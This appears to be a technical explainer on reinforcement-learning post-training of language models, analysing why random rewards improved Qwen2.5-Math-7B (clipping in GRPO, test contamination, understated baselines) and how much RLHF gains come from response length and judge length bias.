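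### What the random reward changed in the model

Before training, 325 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 500 answers contained Python code, which the model could not run, so it predicted the output itself. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in ordinary prose. Training with random rewards raised the frequency of code reasoning from 65% to as much as 95.6%.

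By step 150, the random-reward model had gained 78 correct answers on MATH-500, 64 of them on the 142 problems where it had switched from prose to code. On the 268 problems where it used code both before and after, it lost nine correct answers. The model trained with correct rewards had gained 144 by the same step, but only 36 came from switches to code. Another 62 came from problems it still answered in prose, where its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 88.3%. The two rewards produced gains of the same order but changed the model in different ways.

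This breakdown is only correlational, so Shao and colleagues also intervened on the habit directly. When they forced the untrained model to begin each answer with a statement that it would use Python, accuracy rose by 15.0 points. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. They then did the opposite, rewarding a response only if it contained no Python. The format reward stopped helping, as they had predicted, but the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. They ran this second test with correct, format and incorrect rewards, but not with random rewards, where the question is most pressing.

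A rough calculation also suggests that the shift to code reasoning explains less than half the gain. If accuracy had stayed at 60.9% for answers with code and 28.0% for those in prose, raising the share of code to 95.6% would have added about 10 points. Shao and colleagues found that training can also easily strengthen another helpful habit, avoiding repetition. The starting score was also unusually easy to beat. A prompt containing irrelevant Latin placeholder text raised the untrained model's accuracy to 68.8%, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

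Amplifying a model's habit helps only if that habit makes its answers more accurate. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, but those answers were right only 21% of the time, compared with 40% for its answers without code. OLMo2-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama models never wrote code, so they had no such habit to amplify.

### How clipping could favour likely tokens

The peakiness effect in machine translation came from positive rewards that reinforced whatever the model sampled. This does not explain why random rewards would amplify anything under GRPO, where advantages average zero. The June 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* offered clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the February 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues presents clipping as the explanation.

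In the default set-up, the policy writes 1,024 responses, and GRPO makes eight updates, each using a different 128 of them. Clipping can act only from the second update, after earlier updates to the shared network have changed the token probabilities in the remaining responses.

With coin-flip rewards, clipping on average pulls tokens that have moved outside the clipping range back towards their old probabilities. When a token's ratio of new to old probability has risen above 1.2, clipping sets the gradient to zero if the response's advantage is positive, but the gradient still pushes the token's probability down if the advantage is negative. The two cases are equally likely, so the average push is downwards. When the ratio has fallen below 0.8, clipping removes the downward pushes and leaves the upward ones, so the average push is upwards.

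The pull is lopsided because the limits are proportional to the old probability. Shao and colleagues compare two tokens:

- For a token with an old probability of 0.02, the limits are 0.016 and 0.024. A small change in either direction can take it past a limit.
- For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can reach 1.02, so clipping can push this token back up after a fall, but never cancels an upward push after a rise.

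This comparison doesn't quite prove that likely tokens gain overall, because clipping also acts on their competitors. Suppose there are only two tokens, with old probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, that advantages are +1 or −1, and that earlier updates have moved the gap between the tokens' underlying scores by 1.21 in either direction. This shift is exaggerated to make the arithmetic easier to see.

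| After the shift | Favourite | Other token | Outside the limits | Average push on the score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite rose | 0.95 | 0.05 | Other token only | −0.02 |
| Favourite fell | 0.63 | 0.37 | Both tokens | +0.23 |

Clipping resists the fall in the favourite's probability about ten times as strongly as the rise. When the next batch begins, the current policy becomes the old one, and the clipping limits move with it. Rises can therefore accumulate, while clipping partly reverses the falls.

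Chen and colleagues formalise the asymmetry more simply. If clipping kept every ratio at or below 1.2, a token with probability 0.50 could gain 0.10 in a round, but a token with probability 0.02 could gain only 0.004. This is an idealisation because, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out, clipping changes the objective without confining the ratios to the interval.

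Under random rewards, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose during training with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it, which fits the mechanism. Lambert also recalls that he and his colleagues suspected before the test that clipping was making code reasoning more common, because the *DAPO* team had already blamed the upper limit for holding back unlikely tokens in ordinary training. However, when Chen and colleagues repeated the random-reward training, they found that clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and it is disputed whether so rare an intervention could produce such a large gain.

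### Three ways to remove clipping

Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by removing clipping in three ways. In one, they deleted it from the code. In the other two, they kept the code but made only one update per batch, so every ratio stayed at 1 and clipping had no effect.

| Change | Updates per batch | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete clipping | 8 | Nothing limits large updates |
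| Raise the mini-batch from 128 responses to 1,024 | 1 | One eighth as many updates, each averaging over more responses |
| Cut the rollout batch from 64 prompts to 8 | 1 | One eighth as many updates and responses per step |

With clipping, random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points and made code reasoning more common. None of the three alternatives produced a robust gain within 650 steps. When Shao and colleagues repeated the comparison with several seeds, the runs with clipping improved consistently, while those with clipping deleted varied greatly and some reached high accuracy. The single-update runs stayed within a narrow range and settled at an intermediate accuracy.

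Removing clipping gives the closest comparison because it keeps the number of updates the same. The average results support the proposed mechanism. But runs without clipping occasionally improved greatly under random rewards too, so a large gain in one run is not evidence that clipping caused it. Removing clipping also makes training noisier, which could hide a drift with another cause.

The single-update runs are weaker evidence than they look because they made fewer updates per step, which gave the policy less opportunity to move in any direction, whatever the cause. They made 650 updates in 650 steps, while the default set-up makes that many in about 81 steps. Matching the 2,400 updates in the main 300-step experiment would have required 2,400 steps.

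Variation between seeds makes small comparisons of this kind hard to interpret. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which uses random rewards to probe what language models can do, compared two training conditions over five matched sets of seeds. Their mean gains differed by 35.7 points, but the p-value was 0.25, so a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. An exact two-sided test that randomly swaps the labels within five matched pairs cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so five seeds per condition would not reach the usual 0.05 threshold under that test even if every pair favoured clipping.

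### PPO and GRPO against RLOO and REBEL

In a crossed design, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B models on the MATH dataset with PPO, GRPO, RLOO and REBEL, using both random and correct rewards. The random-reward runs are unusually easy to interpret because their correct average gradient is known to be zero.

RLOO's gradient estimate is unbiased, so random rewards should push it nowhere on average. REBEL takes a different route. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, it adjusts the policy to minimise

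$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\right)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. In words, if one response earned more than the other, its log probability should rise by a proportionate amount relative to the other's. Under random rewards, the difference in reward averages zero, so the best prediction is no change.

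The results matched these expectations. RLOO and REBEL improved accuracy with correct rewards and left it roughly unchanged with random ones. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably under random rewards, but in no consistent direction. GRPO, for example, improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another. Oertell and colleagues conclude that PPO and GRPO do not follow the true policy gradient, and they attribute this to heuristics such as clipping and normalisation.

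The opposite outcomes are hard to reconcile with the explanation in *Spurious Rewards*. If clipping reliably strengthens code reasoning, and code reasoning reliably helps this model, GRPO should usually improve it. The decline with one seed shows that other sources of variation can outweigh any average gain. Two seeds with opposite results can't establish the average direction. They also can't separate bias from noise, because an unbiased algorithm with large enough steps could also improve the model with one seed and harm it with another.

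Oertell and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence of a directional bias. They used a two-armed bandit, a problem with two actions and no text, and made both actions equally good on average. REINFORCE showed no preference, whereas GRPO favoured whichever action the starting policy had made more likely. This matches the predicted effect of clipping and can't be explained by memorised test questions or a tendency to use Python. The experiment shows that the bias can exist, but doesn't measure its size in a language model.

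*Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) reported similar evidence for PPO well before this debate. It compared PPO with a plain policy gradient on bandits with informative rewards, using ten seeds. When the starting policy favoured an inferior action, PPO could get stuck on it, while the plain policy gradient could still find the best action. The paper attributes the problem mainly to PPO's fixed clipping range.

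For the language models, RLOO and GRPO differ in more than clipping. Lambert shows that if GRPO stops dividing by the standard deviation, its advantages equal RLOO's up to a factor of $G/(G-1)$, which is only 1.07 for a group of 16. Normalisation alone can't bias an unclipped update under random rewards, because the advantages still average zero. How fresh the samples are may matter more than how the advantages are computed. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) replaced GRPO with RLOO under rewards from an AI judge and improved performance. Removing GRPO's normalisation gave no clear benefit, so the paper credits RLOO's use of responses from the current policy. A random-reward comparison would isolate clipping better if both algorithms reused their batches equally often.

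### From GRPO to PPO with a learned reward model

Oertell and colleagues' PPO runs narrow the gap between these experiments and RLHF, but several differences remain. The most basic is that coin flips replaced an answer checker here, whereas RLHF uses a learned reward model. A learned model's scores carry some information about quality, so the true gradient is no longer zero, and any bias from clipping is added to a real signal. Neither experiment measured how large the bias would be relative to that signal.

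Shao and colleagues left out the KL penalty that RLHF usually includes. With random scores, as with constant ones, the penalty would pull a drifting policy back towards the reference model, so the same clipping bias could change the policy much less in an RLHF run than in *Spurious Rewards*.

PPO's critic also affects which clipping limit applies. Suppose a response earns a reward of 1. In a GRPO group with an average reward of 0.5, its advantage is positive, so only the upper limit can block its updates. If a PPO critic had predicted 1.2, the advantage would be negative, and only the lower limit could block them. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* notes that changing the baseline can therefore alter the clipped objective, and possibly the policy that maximises it. Critic errors can also change the policy without clipping, as the derivation for constant rewards showed.

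The two setups also differ in how often training reuses each response. The zero-average argument depends on a token's ratio being unrelated to its advantage. This is a reasonable assumption for Shao and colleagues' runs, where each response contributed to one update. Huang and colleagues' PPO pipeline makes four passes over every batch. After the first pass, the probabilities of tokens with positive advantages have tended to rise, and those of tokens with negative advantages to fall. Clipping then mostly stops movements that the same random reward started, so the size of the bias could differ. Even without clipping, the average update no longer has to be zero.

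The effect of clipping also depends on the starting model. If clipping towards likely behaviour helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it did so because the method the model already used most was also its better one. An SFT dialogue model's most common habits might be ones that human judges like or ones they dislike, and we can't learn which from maths scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists test-set contamination and model strength alongside clipping as possible explanations for the original gains.

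The version of *Spurious Rewards* accepted at ICML recommends random and other uninformative rewards as routine controls. A close equivalent for RLHF would be to shuffle the reward-model scores among the responses in each batch before PPO uses them. This would remove the link between a response and its score but keep the scores' average and spread, and therefore the balance between reward and KL penalty at the start of training.

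## Why the random-reward results are disputed

Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B because clipping strengthens whatever a model already does most often, and this model already had a habit that helped. Other researchers dispute one or both parts of this explanation. Some think the model had memorised the test, or that a poor prompt made its starting score too low. Others accept that random rewards can improve a model but doubt that clipping is the reason. Most of their experiments used GRPO with coin flips or an answer checker, and none used a learned reward model.

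### Memorised test questions

Language models train on web text, which can include benchmark questions and their solutions. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may need only a little further training to reproduce an answer it has memorised, and training with random rewards might be enough.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination by showing models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem word for word.

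This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen MATH-500, but it doesn't show that memory produced the random-reward gain. To test that, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, such as

$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2$$

They trained the model with GRPO on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on another 300. Exact answers were so rare that an all-or-nothing reward made training unstable, so their correct reward gave partial credit:

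$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the true answer and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The answer to the problem above is about 8586.0004. A response of 8586 gets a reward of almost 1, while 8590 gets about 0.5 because it is off by more than 1 but has a tiny relative error.

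With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Training with random rewards was erratic. It produced small gains on five-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attribute to learning the answer format, but these gains faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

However, the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in requiring long calculations with decimal answers, so a habit that helps with ordinary competition problems might not help with these, even without contamination. The correct reward also gave graded feedback, whereas the random one was always 0 or 1. A closer test would use new problems in the style of MATH-500.

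*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds a marginal gain on LiveMathBench for a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model from Shao and colleagues' experiments. Training improved results on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and the paper attributes this to better formatting and abilities the model already had. Memorised answers therefore don't seem to account for every gain, although the gain without them was small.

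Results on Minerva Math, another benchmark, are harder to explain by verbatim memory. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* lists Minerva Math and MATH-500 as the two tests on which uninformative rewards changed accuracy most. Yet when Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each Minerva problem, the model completed only 0.37% of the problems exactly. It might still have seen the same problems in different words, which this test would not detect.

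Contamination is also compatible with the clipping explanation. Wu and colleagues argue that clipping favours the tokens of a memorised answer because they already have high probabilities. On ten-step arithmetic, where a typical token has a probability nearer 0.5, they expect clipping to have little effect. In this account, clipping is the mechanism by which training amplifies answers the model memorised through contamination.

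*Mirage or Method?* (2025) proposes more broadly that results such as random-reward gains depend on how well the starting model already fits the task. It measures this fit by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. But pass@k can't distinguish ability from contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers can also score highly.

### An understated starting score

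In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised evaluations of the same models. Most of the papers had substantially understated the starting score, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly evaluated. Possible causes include an unsuitable prompt, a poorly chosen sampling temperature, too short a limit on response length and grading software that missed correct answers in an unexpected format. Some of the official scores had an advantage because the prompts included worked examples, though adding examples requires no training.

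Wu and colleagues identified one such cause, the chat template, a fixed layout that marks where a user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not been trained on this template and scored much worse with it. Much of the model's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it already reached without the template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had been trained on the template, gained little from the same procedure.

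An understated starting score inflates every reward's gain by the same amount. Forcing the model to begin its answers with Python raised Shao and colleagues' starting score by about 15 points. If a better prompt had raised it by as much and left the trained models' scores unchanged, every reward's gain would have been about 15 points smaller.

| | Reported gain | Gain from the higher start |
|---|---|---|
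| Correct reward | 29.1 | 14.1 |
| Random reward | 21.4 | 6.4 |
| Difference | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Random gain as a share of correct gain | 74% | 45% |

The claim that random rewards work nearly as well as correct ones depends on the starting score, although the difference between the two rewards doesn't. A low starting score shows that an easy improvement was available, but it doesn't explain why training on random rewards led the model to it.

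### Whether clipping is strong enough

Chen and colleagues accept that random rewards can improve a model but reject clipping as the source of the gain, partly on the basis of a mathematical bound. They split GRPO's objective for a response into a raw part, which is the objective without clipping, and a correction from the upper clipping limit. The correction can't be large, because clipping is rare and a single small update can't move a token's probability far past the limit. With 16 responses per prompt, 4,096 tokens per response and a learning rate of 5e-7, the raw part is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction. They conclude that clipping supplies no meaningful learning signal.

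However, the bound compares average sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the raw part is as likely to be positive as negative, so its pushes tend to cancel over many updates, while the pushes from clipping may not. Suppose each update combines a random push of size 17 with a steady push of size 1. After $n$ updates, the random pushes typically add up to $17\sqrt{n}$ and the steady ones to $n$, so the steady push overtakes after $17^2 = 289$ updates. Shao and colleagues' main experiment made 2,400 updates. The calculation shows only that the bound can't rule out clipping as the cause of the gain, because the steady part of the real correction could be much smaller than in this example.

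Chen and colleagues' training runs are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards several times, using Shao and colleagues' main settings. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. In Shao and colleagues' own repeated runs, however, accuracy improved consistently only with clipping. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the effect of clipping on accuracy is evidently not robust.

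Clipping had a clearer effect on entropy, which fell during training with clipping and rose without it. Chen and colleagues derive part of this pattern for a policy with two options. Without clipping, small random updates lower entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability between 0.5 and about 0.82, and raise it if the probability is higher. Clipping pushes entropy down. But accuracy improved in some runs where entropy fell and in others where it rose, so a more concentrated policy can't fully explain the improvement. On a harder training set of past AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without meaningful improvement.

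Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model further trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, improved both with and without clipping. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then fell sharply around step 150 when the gradients exploded. QwQ-32B made steady early gains when trained on AIME problems.

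These results weaken the case that the effect is specific to Qwen2.5-Math, but they don't rule out contamination. QwQ is also a Qwen model, and Chen and colleagues report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the Llama model's base and teacher models. Their better evidence is that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller and possibly contaminated model, did not make similar gains, so contamination alone is probably not enough to produce them.

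Their own explanation is a model of "reward misalignment", which concerns how random rewards treat correct responses. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ responses to a prompt are correct. After subtracting the group average, a correct reward would give those responses a total of $n(G-n)/G$. Coin flips give them some other total, and Chen and colleagues define the damage as the shortfall. Its mean and variance are

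$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \text{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

With 16 responses, the mean damage is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.66. This fits their observation that training was smoother for models that started near 70% accuracy than for those that started near 50%. They also prove that rewarding wrong answers accounts for a shrinking share of the damage once most responses are correct. They therefore expect stronger models to be more likely to benefit.

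However, the mean damage is also 1.75 if only 2 of the 16 responses are correct, because the formula is symmetric. More importantly, the mean damage equals the total that a correct reward would have supplied. Coin-flip rewards therefore give correct responses no net reinforcement on average, however strong the model is. The theory can help explain why random rewards disrupt some models less than others, but it doesn't explain why they would improve a model.

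### Two starting models, the same responses

In ordinary GRPO, a stronger model also writes better responses, so comparing two models changes the training data as well as the learner. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues separated these two factors. They used two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2-7B. The earlier one came from the end of pretraining, and the later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens from a more specialised mixture that included school-style maths problems.

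Each of the two checkpoints wrote four responses to each of 500 arithmetic questions. The team assigned rewards by coin flip, then trained both checkpoints on each checkpoint's responses. They did this 16 times, with new responses and rewards each time, for 64 runs in all, and tested every model on 200 other questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent and gains in percentage points. The medians come from the individual scores.

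| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Start | Mean gain | Median final score | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 2.75 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 11.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 4.5 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 19.0 | 57.0 |

Within each repetition, both learners trained on the same responses with the same rewards, so the coin flips rewarded the same wrong answers and left the same right answers unrewarded. Reward misalignment depends on how many of each there were, so it can't explain why the later checkpoint gained more. Both learners also started with identical adapters, the small sets of added weights that training adjusts. The difference must therefore come from the starting model, although the experiment doesn't show which property of the model matters.

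Mao and colleagues generated the test questions from templates, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers. But the later checkpoint had been trained on similar problems, which may have helped it answer this type of question.

The updates used no clipping, so these gains didn't depend on it. Unlike GRPO, the updates also used saved responses without correcting for changes in the policy. The average first-order effect of the coin-flip rewards was still zero, but Mao and colleagues point out that random updates can change average behaviour through second-order effects. Intuitively, a step in one direction can help more than the opposite step hurts. A model that starts at 13.5% also has much more room to rise than to fall.

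The best scores are a misleading measure of these gains. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's responses, its best run reached 80.0%, but nine of the 16 runs ended below the starting score. Without the best run, the mean gain would fall from 4.5 points to about 0.4. The later checkpoint also got its highest score from the earlier checkpoint's responses, even though its mean and median were higher when it trained on its own.

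The best score across runs tends to rise as researchers add runs, even if the training method stays the same. Choosing the best run also requires the correct answers, which brings back some of the information that random rewards were meant to exclude. The best score shows that an outcome is possible, but researchers need the mean across runs to estimate what the procedure does on average.

Even the differences in means are uncertain. The later checkpoint gained 3.9 points more than the earlier one on the first set of responses (95% interval −5.1 to 14.8) and 10.7 points more on the second (3.3 to 19.0). Of six tests planned in advance, only one remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In that test, the later checkpoint's score changed more, in either direction, when both checkpoints trained on the earlier checkpoint's responses.

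The results also depend on the scoring method. The models often answered a question and then invented another, and the main scorer could take the number it graded from the invented question. A second scorer ignored everything after the start of a new question. It gave the earlier checkpoint 41.5% and the later one 14.5% before training, which reverses their order under the main scorer. After training, the earlier checkpoint's average fell to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on the responses, while the later one's rose to 38.4% or 39.3%. The later checkpoint still benefited more, but which checkpoint was stronger at the start depends on the scorer. Mao and colleagues had not validated the second scorer, so neither set of scores establishes which was stronger.

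The prompts used in training also affect how much random rewards change a model's accuracy. Mao and colleagues trained a later OLMo-2 checkpoint on questions made of random tokens, 32 times with a maths instruction around the question and 32 times without. With the instruction, final accuracy ranged from 0% to 68.5%, and average accuracy fell from about 20.5% to 17.5%. Without it, accuracy barely changed.

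There is some evidence that the effect of reward errors depends on the starting model under PPO as well. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which an answer checker supplied the reward and the researchers reversed it for a fraction of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed.

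### Subtracting a random-reward control

Given these disputes, it is tempting to use the random-reward run as a control and subtract its score from the correct-reward score. Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, argues that the difference is easy to misread. Let $F$ be the accuracy of the untrained (frozen) model, and let $R$, $M$ and $C$ be its accuracy after training with random rewards, majority-vote rewards and correct rewards. Then

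$$C - F = (R - F) + (M - R) + (C - M)$$

This decomposition is called telescoping because the intermediate terms cancel. Gao calls the second bracket "elicitation", the gain from reinforcing the model's most common answer, and the third "reward design", the further gain from knowing which answers are correct. The difference between the correct-reward and random-reward results is the sum of these two gains.

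Gao's main results come from a tabular simulator, which trains no language model. It represents each problem by one number, the chance that the starting model's most common answer is correct. With that chance set at 0.80, the results were:

| Step | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Frozen to random | −0.2 |
| Random to majority vote | +11.6 |
| Majority vote to correct | +0.7 |

The simulated model started at 76.2% accuracy. Correct rewards beat random rewards by 12.2 points after rounding, and Gao attributes only 5% of that gap to reward design. When the most common answer was correct only 20% of the time, majority voting lowered accuracy by 7.6 points and correct rewards then raised it by 26.9. Reward design's share of the gap became 139% because its gain also had to offset the loss from majority voting.

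The equation is true by construction, but the split depends on the choice of intermediate reward. Majority voting is one option, though it carries some information about correctness because common answers are often right. Shao and colleagues' results allow the same calculation with two different intermediate rewards, and correct minus random is 7.7 points in both cases.

| Intermediate reward | Random to intermediate | Intermediate to correct | Share attributed to the last step |
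|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +5.7 | +2.0 | 26% |
| Format | −7.6 | +15.3 | 199% |

Neither share is the true contribution of correctness. The difference between the results with correct and random rewards estimates the effect of replacing random rewards with correct ones in a given training set-up, and it needs no adjustment for that purpose. Gao calls this difference a biased estimate of the reward-design effect, but it is biased only if that effect is defined relative to majority voting.

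The simulator also doesn't reproduce the disputed result. Its random rewards never changed accuracy by more than 0.3 points, whereas Shao and colleagues reported a gain of 21.4 points. Gao's "re-audits" of published results are further simulations, labelled "Qwen-Math-like" and "OLMo/Llama-like", and don't rerun the published experiments or reanalyse their data. The simulated Qwen-Math-like model starts at 76.3%, far above the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues measured. The conclusion that elicitation accounts for 98% of the simulated model's gain therefore reflects the simulator's assumptions and can't be applied to Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

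Gao also trained two small language models with GRPO, but these runs are too small to confirm the pattern in the simulator. The models were tested on only 50 problems. Majority voting beat random rewards by two problems (4 points) for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and trailed by one problem (2 points) for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Gao treats Qwen as the model with the stronger starting ability, although it began at 44% and Llama at 50%.

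Subtracting the random-reward gain from the correct-reward gain also assumes that the optimiser contributes equally under both rewards, and Shao and colleagues' breakdown suggests that it didn't. Switches from prose to code accounted for 36 of the 144 answers gained with correct rewards by step 150, and 64 of the 78 gained with random ones. The two gains differ by 66 answers in total, but by 94 when the switches are left out. If the optimiser caused the switches, subtracting the totals removes too much, because it takes away 64 answers gained by switching when the correct-reward run had only 36. Shuffling reward-model scores in PPO could create the same problem, since the critic and the policy's drift would both respond differently to the shuffled scores.

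## Replacing the reward model with response length

A random reward removes all the information in a reward model's scores. A milder test keeps one crude feature, such as length, and discards the rest. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of the improvement from RLHF comes from length, since models trained to be helpful usually end up writing longer answers. The experiments used PPO with learned reward models, so their results bear on RLHF more directly than results from experiments that used coin flips or answer checkers as the reward.

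They trained Llama-7B, a small open model, using LoRA adapters instead of updating the whole network. Most PPO runs lasted 150 to 200 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.04. The preferences came from three datasets:

- WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to open-ended questions.
- Stack contains technical questions, and the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes.
- RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, with instructions that made one of them worse.

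AlpacaFarm's panel of 12 simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared answers to 500 held-out prompts per dataset. The PPO model beat the SFT model 58% of the time on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Its average answer length also grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

### Comparing answers of the same length

To see how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length into 20-token bins and compared the two models' rewards within each bin. Here is an invented example with two bins and 100 answers from each model.

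| Length | SFT answers | Mean reward | PPO answers | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 0.0 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Long | 20 | 1.0 | 80 | 1.1 |

The average reward rises from 0.20 to 0.90, a gain of 0.70, but answers of a given length improve by only 0.10. So 0.10/0.70, or 14%, of the gain is not due to length. The rest comes from the model writing more long answers. If the improvement varies between length bins, the method weights each bin by the number of answers it holds from both models.

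In the real data, the share of the reward gain not due to length was 2.0% on WebGPT, 53.4% on Stack and 27.2% on RLCD. Tripling the KL coefficient on WebGPT cut the total reward gain from 0.82 to 0.20, but the part not due to length stayed about the same (0.02 and 0.03). Stack may have had the highest share because its answers were already close to the length limit, which left PPO little room to lengthen them.

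These shares don't measure the causal effect of length. A longer answer often contains more facts, and this method counts any reward for those facts as reward for length. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes isolating one attribute by having a language model rewrite each answer to change the attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back. Comparing the scores of the two rewrites tends to cancel side effects of rewriting, such as corrected typos. The WebGPT figure of 2.0% may also rest on a small part of the data, because the two models averaged 100 and 230 tokens and so probably wrote few answers of similar length.

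### A reward that only counts tokens

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{N} - 1\right|$$

where $N$ is a target length. The reward is 1 at the target and falls at the same rate on either side. The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT and 120 for RLCD. Versions of the paper differ on Stack, giving 200 or 250, and 250 fits the results better because the trained model's answers averaged 252 tokens. The KL penalty stayed in place.

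They also tried the length reward without the KL penalty, and ran a control with no training, in which they sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. The table gives win rates over the SFT model, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only PPO | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
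| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Compared against the SFT model, PPO with a length-only reward, which ignores the question, did about as well as standard PPO with a learned reward model. But on WebGPT, standard PPO's answers were almost twice as long as those from length-only PPO. The length reward would score a 230-token answer 0.53 and a 100-token answer 0.64, so it would have discouraged answers as long as standard PPO's.

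Similar win rates also don't show that the learned reward added nothing. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, not counting variation between training runs. More importantly, two policies can beat a weak opponent equally often and still differ in quality. In direct comparisons with standard PPO, length-only PPO won 48% on WebGPT and RLCD but only 43% on Stack, a statistically significant loss. The Stack model therefore gained something from the learned reward that the judges preferred and that the length rule did not provide.

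Length alone doesn't fully explain the success of length-only PPO either. On Stack, picking the longest of eight answers achieved nearly the whole gain. On WebGPT and RLCD, it achieved little or none of it, even though the answers it picked were longer than those from length-only PPO.

This is puzzling given Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the ideal policy. If the reward depends only on length, the formula multiplies the probability of every answer of a given length by the same factor. The ideal policy might write 150-token answers to a question more or less often, but the relative probabilities of those answers would stay the same. Picking the longest of eight answers has the same property. Any difference in quality between the two methods should therefore come from the mix of lengths. For example, the longest of eight might ramble, whereas the length rule discourages answers beyond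 the target.

Alternatively, PPO may have changed the text in ways the reward didn't incentivise, since a short run may not reach the ideal policy. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the learning dynamics of RLHF may be beneficial in themselves, which would be an optimiser effect. Resampling SFT answers to match the lengths of answers from length-only PPO would help separate these explanations.

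The KL penalty also contributed, since without it the RLCD win rate fell from 64% to 51% and answers overshot the 120-token target. Length-only PPO therefore relied on staying close to an SFT model that could already write reasonable answers.

### Length bias in the judge

If the judge favours long answers, training on length alone can raise the win rate without making answers better. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this bias in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when they prompted it to be concise and 64.3% when they prompted it to be detailed.

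Their correction fits a regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

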